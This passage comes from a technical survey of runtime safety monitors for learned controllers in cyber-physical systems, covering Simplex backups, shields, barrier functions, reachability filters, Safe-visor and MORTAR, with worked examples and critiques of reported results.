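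Phan and colleagues also tried to remove the cause of the takeovers by retraining the network while the backup was in control. The network continued to output actions, which were simulated instead of being sent to the plant. Actions that would have led out of the recovery region received a large penalty. Before retraining, the rover's network output such an action in 100 of 1,000 test runs, and the rover reached its target in 865. After about 71,000 updates, the network did so in 8 runs, and the rover reached its target in 970. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so some of this improvement may not carry over to new surroundings.

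### Building the region for the present situation

A single region computed before deployment has to hold in every situation the system might meet. For example, a path-following robot can recover from a larger error on a gentle bend than on a sharp one, but a single region has to allow for the sharpest bend everywhere. Jäger and colleagues avoid this by computing separate regions in advance and combining the relevant ones during operation.

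The robot is a delivery vehicle that must stay within 1 m of its path. Its state is its sideways distance from the path and its heading error. The backup is a standard path-following method that steers towards a point further along the path. The computation first finds an ellipsoid of small errors from which the backup converges to the path at any curvature. It then divides the possible states into cells and uses reachability analysis to test each cell for a narrow range of curvatures. A cell passes if every trajectory from it stays within the 1 m limit and enters the ellipsoid within 3.5 s. Cells that fail are split and tested again, down to a minimum size. The computation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for one backup.

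During operation, the monitor estimates which curvatures the robot may meet while it recovers and keeps only the cells that passed for all of them. On a stretch of gentle bends, it can ignore the results for sharp ones, which leaves a larger region of cells.

The design also allows several backups, and the AI controller keeps control as long as at least one of them could recover from the predicted state. Jäger and colleagues used a slow backup with a large region and another that recovers faster. The slow backup can start the recovery and pass control to the faster one once the robot enters the faster one's region. The AI controller regains control only when the error is well inside the ellipsoid.

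To test the monitor, the supervised controller's steering was reversed for 3 s. In 1,000 simulated runs with each setup, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from its path. The simulations used the same equations as the region computation. With two backups, the robot was on average 0.44 m off its path at takeover, compared with 0.39 m with the fast backup alone, so the second backup had only a small benefit, allowing the supervised controller to deviate 5 cm further before takeover.

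Predicting one control step (0.05 s) ahead was enough in these simulations but not on the real robot. The table shows the largest deviation from the path in tests on three circular tracks.

| Prediction time | Slow backup | Fast backup | Both backups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

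The equations leave out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. Predicting further ahead compensates by triggering the switch earlier, just as allowing for a 0.5 s delay moves the takeover in the car example from 25 m to 27.5 m. With a prediction time of 0.5 s, only the setup with both backups broke the 1 m limit, in 3 of 43 interventions. A design that uses more of the computed region has less room for errors in the equations.

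No violation occurred in 70 interventions with a prediction time of 0.75 s, but with so few interventions, the true violation rate could be as high as 4% at 95% confidence. Jäger and colleagues chose the prediction time by experiment, so the safety of the real robot depends on these tests as well as on the proof. They suggest including the missing effects when computing the region, which would make the region smaller but better justify the margin.

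Jäger and colleagues also used the monitor with a neural network trained to drive on recordings of a human operator. In three runs on an urban track, with a prediction time of 0.6 s, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path, and the backups took control about once per run, for at most 1.05 s. They do not report how the network drove without the backups, so it is unclear whether the interventions prevented any violations. The monitor's decisions took 0.03 ms on average and 4.1 ms at most, well within the 50 ms control period.

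### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

Designers normally keep the output of learned components out of the monitor and the backup, so that an error in the AI software does not also disable the protection against it. This makes the monitor reliable but limits the information it can use. Perception Simplex, for example, is designed to keep a self-driving car from hitting obstacles that its neural network misses. Its safety layer detects obstacles by applying a simple geometric method to lidar data (distance measurements from a laser scanner). Engineers can calculate how tall an obstacle has to be for the method to detect it at a given distance. The method does not identify lanes, however, so the car may make an emergency stop for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

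Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, let the safety layer use the network's lane detection. It still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the accelerator for one in a neighboring lane and ignores anything further away. (Sha, who pioneered Simplex, is one of the paper's co-authors.)

They allow a learned output only if it is independent of the function that the safety layer guards, here obstacle detection. Two functions are independent if neither uses the other's results, directly or through other components. Lane detection qualifies if it does not use the list of detected obstacles and obstacle detection does not use the lanes. A learned step that prepares data for obstacle detection does not qualify, because one error there could make the network miss an obstacle and also mislead the safety layer. Outputs computed from the detected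 obstacles are also excluded, because they would create a feedback loop that the analysis does not cover.

Under this condition, the safety layer still protects the car when obstacle detection alone fails. Perception Simplex guarantees no more, because a car with faulty lane detection can leave its lane whatever the safety layer does. But the new connection increases the risk when obstacle detection and lane detection both fail. Suppose that faulty lane detection alone would cause an accident in 10% of cases and a missed obstacle in 90%, and that faulty lane detection misleads the safety layer half the time. When both functions fail, the probability of an accident is 10% with Perception Simplex, about 50% with Synergistic Simplex and 91% with no safety layer. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but its size depends on how often faulty lane detection misleads the safety layer.

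It also depends on how often both functions fail together. In the test system, lane and obstacle detection come from the same driving model and use the same camera and lidar data. The formal condition permits this because neither output feeds into the other, but glare or an unusual scene could corrupt both at once.

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in the CARLA driving simulator with an obstacle that the network had missed, using 10 runs for each setup. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the network alone crashed in every run, while both safety layers, Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex, stopped the car every time. With the obstacle in the next lane, no setup crashed. The network alone finished the route in all 10 runs, Perception Simplex in 1 and Synergistic Simplex in 7. This is a large gain over Perception Simplex, but the researchers assumed correct lane detection,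 so they did not test the risk that the new connection adds. They also assumed working sensors and stationary obstacles.

The safety layer can also send the missed obstacle's position back to the AI software and request a new plan, braking only if that plan is also unsafe. In a separate test with a planner that accepts obstacle positions as constraints, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane.

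### Choosing among several AI controllers

When one AI controller becomes unreliable, another may still do the job better than a cautious backup. In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a monitor to choose among several AI controllers based on context such as the weather, time of day, road type and distance to the car ahead. If none of them seems reliable enough, the monitor switches to a fail-safe controller.

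For each controller, the monitor estimates the probability of a violation with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the context features into a number between 0 and 1. A learning algorithm fits the weights using simulations. In each round, it picks the combination of controller and context with the most uncertain estimate, simulates that combination, records whether the car broke the requirement, and updates the weights. This gives more information per simulation than picking combinations at random.

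The method bounds regret, which is the difference in violation probability between the chosen controller and the best available one, in the context where this difference is largest. After *T* rounds, the bound is proportional to log *T* / √*T*, so going from 1,000 to 4,000 rounds reduces it by about 40%. The bound assumes that logistic regression describes the true probabilities well. It is also relative to the best available controller, so if every controller fails in 40% of runs in heavy rain, the system still fails in 40% of those runs even with zero regret.

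Luque-Cerpa and colleagues tested this in CARLA with 15 controllers, each trained for one kind of situation. When they averaged the controllers' outputs, a common way to combine them, more than half of the lane-keeping runs and almost 90% of the city-traffic runs violated the requirement. Choosing one controller by context raised the share of successful runs by around 30 percentage points. When the monitor could switch to the fail-safe, with a 30% tolerance for needless switches, about 80% of lane-keeping runs and 70% of city-traffic runs succeeded.

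The advantage depends on the controllers having different strengths. When all 15 had trained on the full range of conditions, averaging did slightly better at lane keeping than the monitor without the fail-safe.

Even in the best results, 20% to 30% of runs had violations, far more than a Simplex system should allow. In some of these runs, the monitor may have relied on a controller that then failed. Another possible cause is that the monitor switches based on estimated risk without checking whether the fail-safe can still recover. If a pedestrian is already too close when the estimate crosses the threshold, the switch comes too late. A monitor could combine the two methods by choosing the AI controller based on context and checking each of that controller's actions against the fail-safe's recovery region.

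### Errors in the backup, the model and the state estimate

The Simplex guarantee covers any mistake by the AI controller, but only if the backup, the plant model and the state estimate are correct. The backup must also keep running if the AI software crashes, which depends on how engineers isolate the two on the hardware.

Some backup controllers can do very little. Phan and colleagues tested an artificial pancreas, a device that measures a diabetic patient's blood sugar and doses insulin. Its backup can only switch off the pump, because no controller can remove insulin already in the body. The recovery region must therefore exclude every state in which an earlier dose will push the blood sugar too low, even if the current reading is normal.

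If the plant model is wrong, the region calculated from it is wrong too, and the monitor does not detect the error. If a wet road limits the car's braking to 1.5 m/s², the gap after a takeover at 25 m shrinks by 8.3 m instead of 5 m, to 16.7 m. The calculation also assumes that the car ahead keeps its speed. If that car might brake at 5 m/s² to a standstill, the backup would have to take over at a gap of 105 m, or 42.5 m if it could also brake at 5 m/s². The designer has to decide which behavior of other drivers to allow for, because a monitor that allowed for everything would rarely leave the AI controller in control in ordinary traffic.

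The state estimate matters as much. If the gap sensor reads 2 m too high, the monitor switches at a true gap of 23 m and the gap falls to 18 m. Simulations can hide this problem by giving the backup perfect information. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), a monitor for a VLA driving policy switches to CARLA's built-in driver when the planned path conflicts with the navigation command. This backup has a detailed map and the exact positions of all other road users. A real car would have to estimate those positions, possibly from the same camera images that the AI controller misinterpreted.

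Where neural networks produce the state description, Zheng and colleagues recommend that each network report its uncertainty and mark a value as unknown in conditions it wasn't designed for. The monitor can then check whether the backup could recover from every state that fits the data. If the gap could be anywhere from 24 m to 30 m, the monitor has to use 24 m, and the backup should already be braking.

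## Allowing only actions that keep the system safe

When a Simplex monitor rejects a single action, it takes control away from the AI controller, at least for a while. Often a smaller correction would be enough. In the running example, the monitor could limit a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² to 1.25 m/s² and let the controller keep driving. To advise on individual actions, a monitor needs information on where each available action would lead. Engineers can store this information in a table before deployment, or the monitor can compute it from a formula at every control step.

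### How to compute a shield

A shield is a component that blocks actions that could take the system out of its safe states. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, describe the usual way to build one. It treats control as a game in which the controller chooses an action and its surroundings respond with any outcome the model allows. A state is safe if the controller has at least one action that leads to another safe state however the surroundings respond. To find these states, the algorithm starts with every state that meets the requirement, removes those from which every action could lead outside the set, and repeats this until no more can be removed.

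Suppose the car can approach the one ahead at 5, 2.5 or 0 m/s, and in each 1 s step it either holds its speed or brakes at 2.5 m/s². Braking for one step shrinks the gap by 3.75 m if the closing speed starts at 5 m/s, and by 1.25 m if it starts at 2.5 m/s.

1. The computation starts with all gaps of at least 20 m.
2. It removes gaps below 23.75 m at a closing speed of 5 m/s and gaps below 21.25 m at 2.5 m/s, because even a braking car would break the limit within one step.
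3. It removes gaps below 25 m at 5 m/s, because braking from there leads to a state that it removed in step 2.
4. Another pass removes nothing, so the computation ends.

At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the shield allows the car to hold its speed only if the gap is at least 30 m, because the gap will shrink by 5 m in the next step. Between 25 m and 30 m, it allows only braking. At 24 m, the car still meets the requirement, but no action can prevent a later violation.

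Real plants have continuous states, so engineers divide the state space into cells, as Mosaic does. An action is then safe in a cell only if it is safe from every point in the cell, which is often impossible to check exactly. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) simulates each action from evenly spaced points in each cell and records which cells the system reaches. This can miss an outcome that occurs only between the sampled points, so the paper claims statistical safety rather than a proof.

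One of their examples shows why a penalty during training does not replace a shield. A player has to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it, but can hit it only when it is at least 4 m high. Each hit costs 1 point, and letting the ball come to rest costs 1,000. Reinforcement learning found a strategy that needed only about 48 hits in two minutes, but it was not safe despite the large penalty.

A shield for a large system needs a long computation and a huge table. Könighofer and Bloem's survey describes a method that avoids this by analyzing only the next few steps while the system is running, in the time between two decisions. The method has no upper limit on its computing time, so it suits systems that can stop and wait for an answer, unlike a moving car. Another option is to use several "factored" shields, each built from a smaller part of the model. Feng (2025) reports in *Runtime Safety for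 AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that these scale better than a single central shield.

### Before or after the controller's choice

A pre-shield gives the controller a list of permitted actions, and a post-shield corrects the controller's choice afterwards. Both can use the same table. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) turns a pre-shield into a post-shield by picking one action from the list, preferably the controller's own choice if it is listed.

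A post-shield is easier to add to an existing system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which introduced both designs for learned controllers, notes that a post-shield works with a fixed policy that has no information about the shield. A pre-shield needs a controller that can choose from a restricted list of actions. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a software tool for both types, this means training the controller with an algorithm that accepts a mask over the actions.

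The pre-shield's advantage is better performance. In experiments by Brorholt and colleagues, controllers trained with a pre-shield did better than controllers given a post-shield only after training. A controller trained without a shield may rely on actions that the shield will block. For example, it may have learned to approach fast and brake late. If the shield makes it brake early, it ends up in situations that it rarely met in training and has not learned to handle well. However, the comparison changes both where the shield acts and whether the controller trained with it.

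A post-shield can also be active during training, but then the learning algorithm must credit rewards to the right action. Suppose the controller proposes to accelerate, the shield brakes instead, and the car earns a good reward for keeping its distance. If the algorithm credits the reward to accelerating, the controller learns to propose more unsafe actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises that the part of the algorithm that estimates the value of actions should learn from the action the system carried out. In the 2017 paper, the controller can also submit a ranked list of actions. The shield takes the highest-ranked safe one and chooses an action itself only if the whole list is unsafe.

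### When no action is completely safe

In a system with random disturbances, every action may carry some risk, and a strict shield would then block them all. A probabilistic shield calculates each action's probability of keeping the system safe and blocks actions that fall below a threshold. The threshold can be absolute or relative to the safest action. Suppose braking has a 90% chance of keeping the system safe and coasting has an 80% chance. An absolute threshold of 95% would block both and leave the controller with no allowed action. A relative threshold of 95% of the best value, or 85.5%, would block coasting and allow braking.

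Computing a value for each action allows more specific advice than Mosaic's query, which produces only one probability for the current state. The monitor can then check whether the proposed action is the problem and whether a better one exists.

### Barrier functions

A car's acceleration can take any value in a range, so a list of permitted actions becomes an interval. A barrier function makes it possible to calculate this interval with a formula. The function, *h*, assigns a number to each state: positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter then enforces the rule

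rate of change of *h* ≥ −*r* × *h*

where *r* is a rate that the designer chooses. With *r* = 0.5 per second, *h* may fall by at most 7.5 per second when it is 15, but by only 0.5 per second when it is 1. The limit tightens as the edge gets closer, so *h* can approach zero but never cross it.

For the car, a suitable function is

*h* = gap − 20 − *d*² / 5

where *d* is the closing speed. The last term is the distance by which the gap shrinks while the car brakes at 2.5 m/s² to match the speed of the car ahead. (It applies only while the gap is closing.) If the car ahead keeps its speed and the controller's car accelerates at *a*, the gap changes at a rate of −*d* and the closing speed at a rate of *a*, so

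rate of change of *h* = −*d* − (2*d* / 5) × *a*

At a closing speed of 5 m/s, this is −5 − 2*a*. With a gap of 40 m, *h* is 40 − 20 − 5 = 15. The rule requires −5 − 2*a* ≥ −7.5, so the acceleration may be at most 1.25 m/s². If the controller proposes 2 m/s², the filter passes on 1.25 m/s², the nearest permitted value. With a gap of 26 m, *h* is 1, and the rule requires −5 − 2*a* ≥ −0.5. The car must then brake at 2.25 m/s² or harder.

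The table shows the highest acceleration the filter allows at each gap if the car is still closing at 5 m/s. "No limit" means the filter allows the simulated cruise-control car's full 2 m/s².

| Gap | *h* | Limit with *r* = 0.5 per second | Limit with *r* = 2 per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 m | 15 | 1.25 m/s² | no limit |
| 35 m | 10 | 0 m/s² | no limit |
| 30 m | 5 | −1.25 m/s² | no limit |
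| 27.5 m | 2.5 | −1.88 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 26 m | 1 | −2.25 m/s² | −1.5 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |

The higher the rate, the later the filter intervenes and the harder it must brake. If the controller keeps trying to drive at 25 m/s and the rate is 0.5 per second, the filter starts to brake at a gap of 35 m, never brakes harder than about 1.3 m/s², and brings the car smoothly towards the 20 m limit. This avoids the rapid switching of a Simplex system without a return margin.

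When the controller issues several commands, such as steering and braking, the filter looks for the combination closest to the controller's proposal that satisfies the rule. For many machines, the rate of change of *h* depends linearly on the commands, so finding it is a small optimization problem that a computer can solve at every control step. But the closest action is not always the best one for the task, and repeated small corrections can push a diffusion policy away from the motions it has learned.

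Finding *h* is the difficult part. For the car, *h* has to include the braking distance, which depends on the plant. If *h* were just gap − 20, then at a gap of 25 m it would be allowed to fall by at most 2.5 per second but would be falling by 5, and the brakes cannot change the closing speed instantly. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Cheng and others that restricts barrier functions to a simple linear form. Such functions are easy to compute but have to be overly cautious to remain safe.

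The formula also depends on the model of the surroundings. If the car ahead is braking at 1 m/s², the closing speed grows by an extra 1 m/s every second, and the acceleration limit at 40 m drops from 1.25 to 0.25 m/s². A filter designed for a car ahead moving at constant speed would still allow 1.25 m/s², and its braking-distance term would be too small. Where no plant model exists, a learned safety predictor can guide the correction, but it doesn't provide this kind of proof.

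### Reachability filters

A reachability filter relies on the largest set of states from which some sequence of commands can keep the plant safe, and it overrides the controller only at the edge of that set. The recovery region in a Simplex system is usually smaller because it includes only states that one particular backup can handle. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² reaches the edge of the larger set when the gap is 21.6 m, and the filter then has to brake as hard as the car can. A backup that brakes at 2.5 m/s² has to take over at 25 m.

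Intervening only at the last possible moment gives the controller the most freedom, but the interventions are abrupt and leave no room for error. If the brakes respond 0.2 s late, the gap shrinks by another metre and falls below the limit. A barrier filter with a low rate depends less on fast brakes, because the gap is already shrinking slowly when it nears the limit.

To compute the set, engineers usually place a grid over all possible states and work backwards in time. For each grid point, they calculate the smallest margin that the best commands can guarantee from there. Points with a negative result lie outside the set. The car example has only two state variables, the gap and the closing speed, so 100 values for each give 10,000 points. With six variables there are a trillion points, which need 8 terabytes of memory at 8 bytes each. A drone has about twelve variables, which are its position,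 its orientation and how fast each is changing. A grid with 100 values for each would have 10²⁴ points, far more than any computer can store.

Engineers can reduce the number of variables, split the system into parts, or use an approximate set. Like a recovery region, an approximate set must lie inside the true set.

### Safe-visor: a limit on the risk of a whole run

All the filters above judge an action by what might happen next. In a system with random disturbances, a controller could therefore take a risk below the threshold at every step and still be likely to fail by the end of the run. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by counting the risks already taken. In this design, a safety advisor supplies a fallback action at each step, and a supervisor decides whether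 to use that action or the AI controller's.

Before deployment, the engineer builds a finite-state model that approximately tracks the real plant. A backward calculation on this model then finds the lowest-risk action for every state and every remaining number of steps. During operation, the advisor looks up these actions in a table.

The supervisor rejects the AI controller's proposed action if the finite model might no longer track the plant closely enough. Otherwise, it estimates the probability of a violation over the whole run and accepts the action only if that probability is no higher than the tolerated risk. The estimate combines the risks of the steps so far with the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the advisor until the end.

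Suppose the tolerated risk is 10% and the steps so far carried a combined risk of 5%. If the proposed action followed by the advisor's actions carries a risk of 4%, the estimate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.96, or 8.8%, and the supervisor accepts the action. If it carries a risk of 7%, the estimate is 11.7% and the supervisor rejects it. The supervisor would have accepted the same action if the earlier steps had carried less risk. Past risks count even though this run has stayed safe so far, because the guarantee covers all runs from the start, including those in which the same risks led to failure.

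The design guarantees that the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps is at most the tolerated risk, whatever the AI controller proposes. The guarantee depends on the plant model, including the distribution of the disturbances, and on accurate measurements of the state. The tolerated risk can't be lower than the risk of using the advisor alone. The supervisor tracks which parts of the requirement the run has already fulfilled, so the requirement can be more complex than a fixed limit.

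Zhong and colleagues tested the design on models of two physical systems, with 100,000 simulated runs each. In one, a car had to get close to the car ahead within 8 steps, stay there for 3 steps, and keep the gap within fixed limits throughout. The unverified controller chose actions at random and met the requirement in 56% of runs on its own. With the supervisor and advisor, the violation rate stayed within the tolerated 10%. The supervisor accepted only 27% of the random actions and used the advisor's actions the rest of the time.

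The other system was an electric motor whose speed and current had to stay within limits for 7 minutes. Used alone, a DDPG controller trained to follow a target speed violated these limits in every run, possibly because the target was very close to the lower speed limit for 50 s of each run. With Safe-visor, no run violated the limits (the tolerated risk was 0.1%), and the supervisor accepted 85% of the controller's actions. The advisor alone also prevented violations in every run, so the benefit of Safe-visor is that it preserves some of the AI controller's behavior. The acceptance rate measures this benefit only indirectly, since it does not show how well the motor followed its target speed.

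Each decision for the motor took about 0.4 ms, well within its 20 ms control step, but memory was a bigger constraint. The car system has three state variables, and a grid with 100 values for each would need about 149,000 GB, because the model stores a transition probability for every pair of states under every action. Zhong and colleagues cut this to 1.6 MB by reducing the system to one variable, though not every plant allows such a large reduction.

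### Shielding around pedestrians

A shield computed before deployment cannot account for pedestrians' movements, because nobody knows them in advance. Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, compute a new shield at every step from predictions of where nearby pedestrians will go. An LSTM forecasts their positions for the next three steps, and conformal prediction adds a margin around each forecast.

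This method calculates its margin from the 30 most recent prediction errors, whereas the conformal monitors described earlier use a fixed set of calibration runs. Its margin therefore grows when pedestrians start to move less predictably. The method also adjusts the failure probability used to calculate the margin. This probability starts near the target of 5%, falls slightly after each miss (an error larger than the margin), and rises by a much smaller amount after each success.

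With the settings in the paper, the second adjustment has little effect. The margin equals the largest of the last 30 errors whenever the failure probability is between about 3.2% and 6.5%. Each miss lowers that probability by only 0.076 percentage points, so leaving this range would take more than 20 misses. Nearly all of the adaptation comes from replacing old errors with new ones.

The shield marks every grid cell that is too close to a predicted position, allowing for the margin. It then works backwards from the third step, as in the car example, to find actions that avoid these cells. The robot can locate itself only to within a block of four cells, so an action has to be safe for every cell the robot might be in. A planner then chooses the most promising of the remaining actions.

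Sheng and colleagues tested the method in three simulated scenes with recorded pedestrian movements. The robot had to stay at least half a cell away from everyone. The table gives the results for the largest crowd in each scene, averaged over 100 runs. The safety rate is the share of time the robot kept this distance.

| Scene and number of pedestrians | Safety rate, no shield | Safety rate, shield without margin | Safety rate, shield with margin | Travel time, no shield | Travel time, shield with margin |
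| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETH, 65 | 87.2% | 94.3% | 96.7% | 21.2 s | 22.6 s |
| Hotel, 55 | 92.1% | 95.7% | 98.2% | 20.2 s | 20.3 s |
| GC, 200 | 89.5% | 93.1% | 95.1% | 39.6 s | 74.3 s |

The shield alone accounts for more than half of the improvement in each scene, but only the version with the margin reaches 95% in all three. That version nearly doubles the travel time in the densest crowd, and most of that increase also occurs without the margin. Planning a step took 0.35 s on average, compared with 0.28 s without a shield.

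The method guarantees 95% safety as a long-run average over time, not for each run. In the GC results with the full shield, the robot's smallest distance from any pedestrian averaged a quarter of a cell. This is half the required distance, so in most runs the robot must have come too close at least once. The shield also checks only three steps ahead, so it can lead the robot into a place where people then block every way out. The recorded pedestrians do not react to the robot, whereas real people would step aside or change direction.

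### Checking a learned barrier function during operation

Shields and barrier filters are only as reliable as the model behind them. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that tests whether a learned barrier function still fits the system it protects. The function, *B*, has the opposite sign convention to *h*: it is never negative and is at least 1 in unsafe states. *B* is valid if, from every safe state, its expected value at the next step is no higher than its current value. The probability of ever becoming unsafe is then at most the starting value of *B*. For example, if *B* starts at 0.02, the risk is at most 2%.

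A neural network trained to satisfy this condition may fail to do so in states missing from its training data, or when the plant changes. The monitor looks for evidence of this in the form of a bet. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it at every step:

new score = old score × (1 + stake × change in *B*)

The monitor chooses each stake before it observes the change. If *B* is valid, it does not rise on average, so the bet is not favorable. The score then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, just as a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the score does reach 20, the monitor raises an alarm.

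With the highest stake that can never make the score negative, the score equals the current value of *B* divided by its starting value, so it reaches 20 if *B* rises from 0.02 to 0.4. The monitor of Cao and colleagues adapts its stakes to recent changes and bets nothing while *B* is falling overall. If *B* falls from 0.1 to 0.02 and then rises to 0.4, the highest stake gives a score of only 4, while the adaptive monitor can get close to 20 because it bets nothing during most of the fall.

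An alarm means that the system's behavior contradicts the barrier condition, so engineers can no longer rely on the safety bound, although the system may not be near danger. In one test, Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that invalidated a simulated system's barrier function. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, yet the system never became unsafe. These alarms were all false by the usual definition, but they correctly indicated that the barrier function was invalid.

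The monitor limits false alarms but not missed violations. If *B* starts at 0.1 and rises steadily to 1, the score reaches at most 10, so the system can become unsafe without an alarm. The monitor needs no calibration runs, and its guarantee holds throughout the run, whereas the basic conformal monitors for STL cover only one check at a fixed time.

The false-alarm guarantee applies to one run at a time and only if *B* is valid. With a limit of 5%, there could be about five false alarms in 100 runs. To keep the probability of any false alarm in 100 runs below 5%, the engineer would have to lower the limit for each run to 0.05%, which raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 2,000.

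Designers can also vary the threshold during the run. If it starts high and falls to the standard value, the guarantee still holds, but alarms tend to come later. If it starts low and rises to the standard value, alarms can come earlier, but the limit on false alarms is looser. Cao and colleagues used the low start in a test on a simulated robot arm controlled by the VLA policy π0.5. They set the nominal limit to 10%, but by their formula the actual limit was about 27%.

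The arm had to stay inside a box-shaped workspace while faults rotated its motion commands or an outside force pushed its hand. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints. The arm left the workspace in 83 of 180 runs without this stop and in 19 with it. In some of those 19 runs, it left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence. With a constant threshold, which would have kept the false-alarm limit at 10%, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs.

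The monitor raised an alarm in 137 of the 180 runs, so at least 54 of the runs it stopped would have stayed inside the workspace anyway. These unnecessary stops did little harm here because the faults already kept the robot from completing its task in most runs. It completed the task in 12 runs without the stop and in 10 with it. The monitor raised no alarms in runs without a fault.

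## Repairing unsafe actions with a learned safety predictor

Barrier functions and reachability filters need a plant model to correct an action, and many machines have no accurate one. *SHIELD* (2025) gives humanoid robots in unstructured surroundings as an example. *MORTAR* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) replaces the model with a neural network that predicts how well a run will turn out, and uses this network to detect unsafe actions and search for better ones. The method needs only the AI controller's inputs and outputs, so engineers can add it to a controller whose weights they cannot read or change.

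### Predicting the outcome of an action

The predictor takes the current state and the proposed action and estimates the robustness of the whole run. To train it, Wang and colleagues recorded 5,000 runs of 300 steps for each combination of task and controller, or 1.5 million state-action pairs per combination. Well-trained controllers rarely fail, so their runs would give the predictor few failures to learn from. To get more failures, they added random noise to the actions, which lowered the controllers' success rates from 82–100% to 43–79%. They then computed the robustness of each run and labeled all 300 pairs in the run with that value.

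During operation, MORTAR feeds each proposed action to the predictor. If the predicted robustness is at or above a threshold, the robot executes the action unchanged. Otherwise, MORTAR looks for a correction *p* that solves this problem:

minimize (*M*(*s*, *a* + *p*) − *T*)², subject to threshold ≤ *M*(*s*, *a* + *p*) ≤ *T*

Here *M* is the predicted robustness, *s* the state, *a* the proposed action and *T* a target, set at two standard deviations above the average robustness of the training runs. MORTAR aims for this target rather than the highest possible prediction because the action predicted to be safest might not accomplish the task. The corrected action must also stay within two standard deviations of the average action in the training data and within the range of recorded actions.

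An exact solution would take too long, so MORTAR uses the Basic Iterative Method, which researchers developed to create adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network produce a wrong output. MORTAR calculates how the prediction changes with the action, then shifts the action by a fixed step of 0.1 in the direction that brings the prediction closer to the target. It takes at most three steps and stops once the prediction lies between the threshold and the target.

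Suppose a cruise controller proposes to hold the car's speed, the predicted robustness is −1.5 m, and each extra 0.1 m/s² of braking raises the prediction by 1 m. With a threshold of 0, the first step gives −0.5 m and the second +0.5 m, so the search stops at 0.2 m/s² of braking. If the prediction started at −10 m, three steps would raise it only to −7 m. MORTAR has no separate rule for a failed search, so the car would brake at 0.3 m/s² and continue towards the predicted violation.

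Sudden changes in the commands can make a machine oscillate, so MORTAR multiplies the correction by a scaling factor before applying it. It does not recheck the action after scaling. With a factor of 0.5, the car in the first case would brake at only 0.1 m/s², and the prediction would still be −0.5 m.

### Results on five robot-arm tasks

Wang and colleagues tested MORTAR on a simulated robot arm that reached for a point, stacked cubes, inserted a peg into a hole, balanced a ball on a tray and caught a thrown ball. They trained two controllers for each task with the reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and TRPO. For three of the tasks, they also used a requirement with a smaller tolerance.

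The predictors classified 83% to 94% of test pairs correctly. For ball balancing with PPO, the accuracy was 86%, only modestly better than the roughly 79% that a predictor would have achieved by always predicting "safe", since 79% of the noisy runs succeeded. Wang and colleagues do not state whether they kept all the pairs from a run together when they split the data. If they did not, the test set contained near-copies of training pairs with the same labels, which would inflate the accuracy.

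They compared MORTAR with Safe Exploration, a correction layer that Dalal and colleagues introduced in 2018. Safe Exploration learns a linear model of each action's effects and calculates the correction with a formula. The table gives the success rates for the 10 comparisons where at least one method changed the rate by more than 2 percentage points.

| Task, controller and requirement | No repair | Safe Exploration | MORTAR |
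| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peg insertion, PPO | 82% | 74% | 86% |
| Peg insertion, TRPO | 92% | 94% | 98% |
| Ball balancing, TRPO | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| Ball catching, PPO | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Ball catching, TRPO | 97% | 60% | 99% |
| Point reaching, PPO, strict | 66% | 60% | 69% |
| Point reaching, TRPO, strict | 71% | 21% | 73% |
| Cube stacking, PPO, strict | 86% | 83% | 92% |
| Cube stacking, TRPO, strict | 80% | 86% | 83% |
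| Ball balancing, PPO, strict | 21% | 20% | 29% |

MORTAR raised the success rate in 10 of the 16 comparisons, while Safe Exploration lowered it in 10. Wang and colleagues suggest that a linear model is too simple for these tasks. Most of MORTAR's gains are small, and chance could account for those of 1 to 3 points, since the rates are averages over three random seeds with no measure of spread. The paper also doesn't test random corrections of the same size, which would have shown how much the predictor's guidance contributed.

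The 93% for ball balancing with TRPO is probably a mistake, because it conflicts with the rest of the paper. A second table gives 100% for the same setup, and the text states that MORTAR had the highest success rate on every task under the standard requirements. Under the strict requirement, MORTAR kept the ball within 0.1 of the tray's center in 99% of runs, and those runs also meet the standard limit of 0.25.

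With PPO, the share of runs that met the strict limit rose from 21% to 29% with repair, which is hard to explain. Without repair, 98% of runs met the standard limit, so 77% met the standard limit but not the strict one. The predictor was trained only on labels for the standard limit. At the threshold of 0 that Wang and colleagues used in the accuracy test, an accurate predictor would have classified those runs as safe, and their actions would not have been repaired. The gain must have come from false alarms that happened to help, from a higher threshold that the paper does not mention, or from chance.

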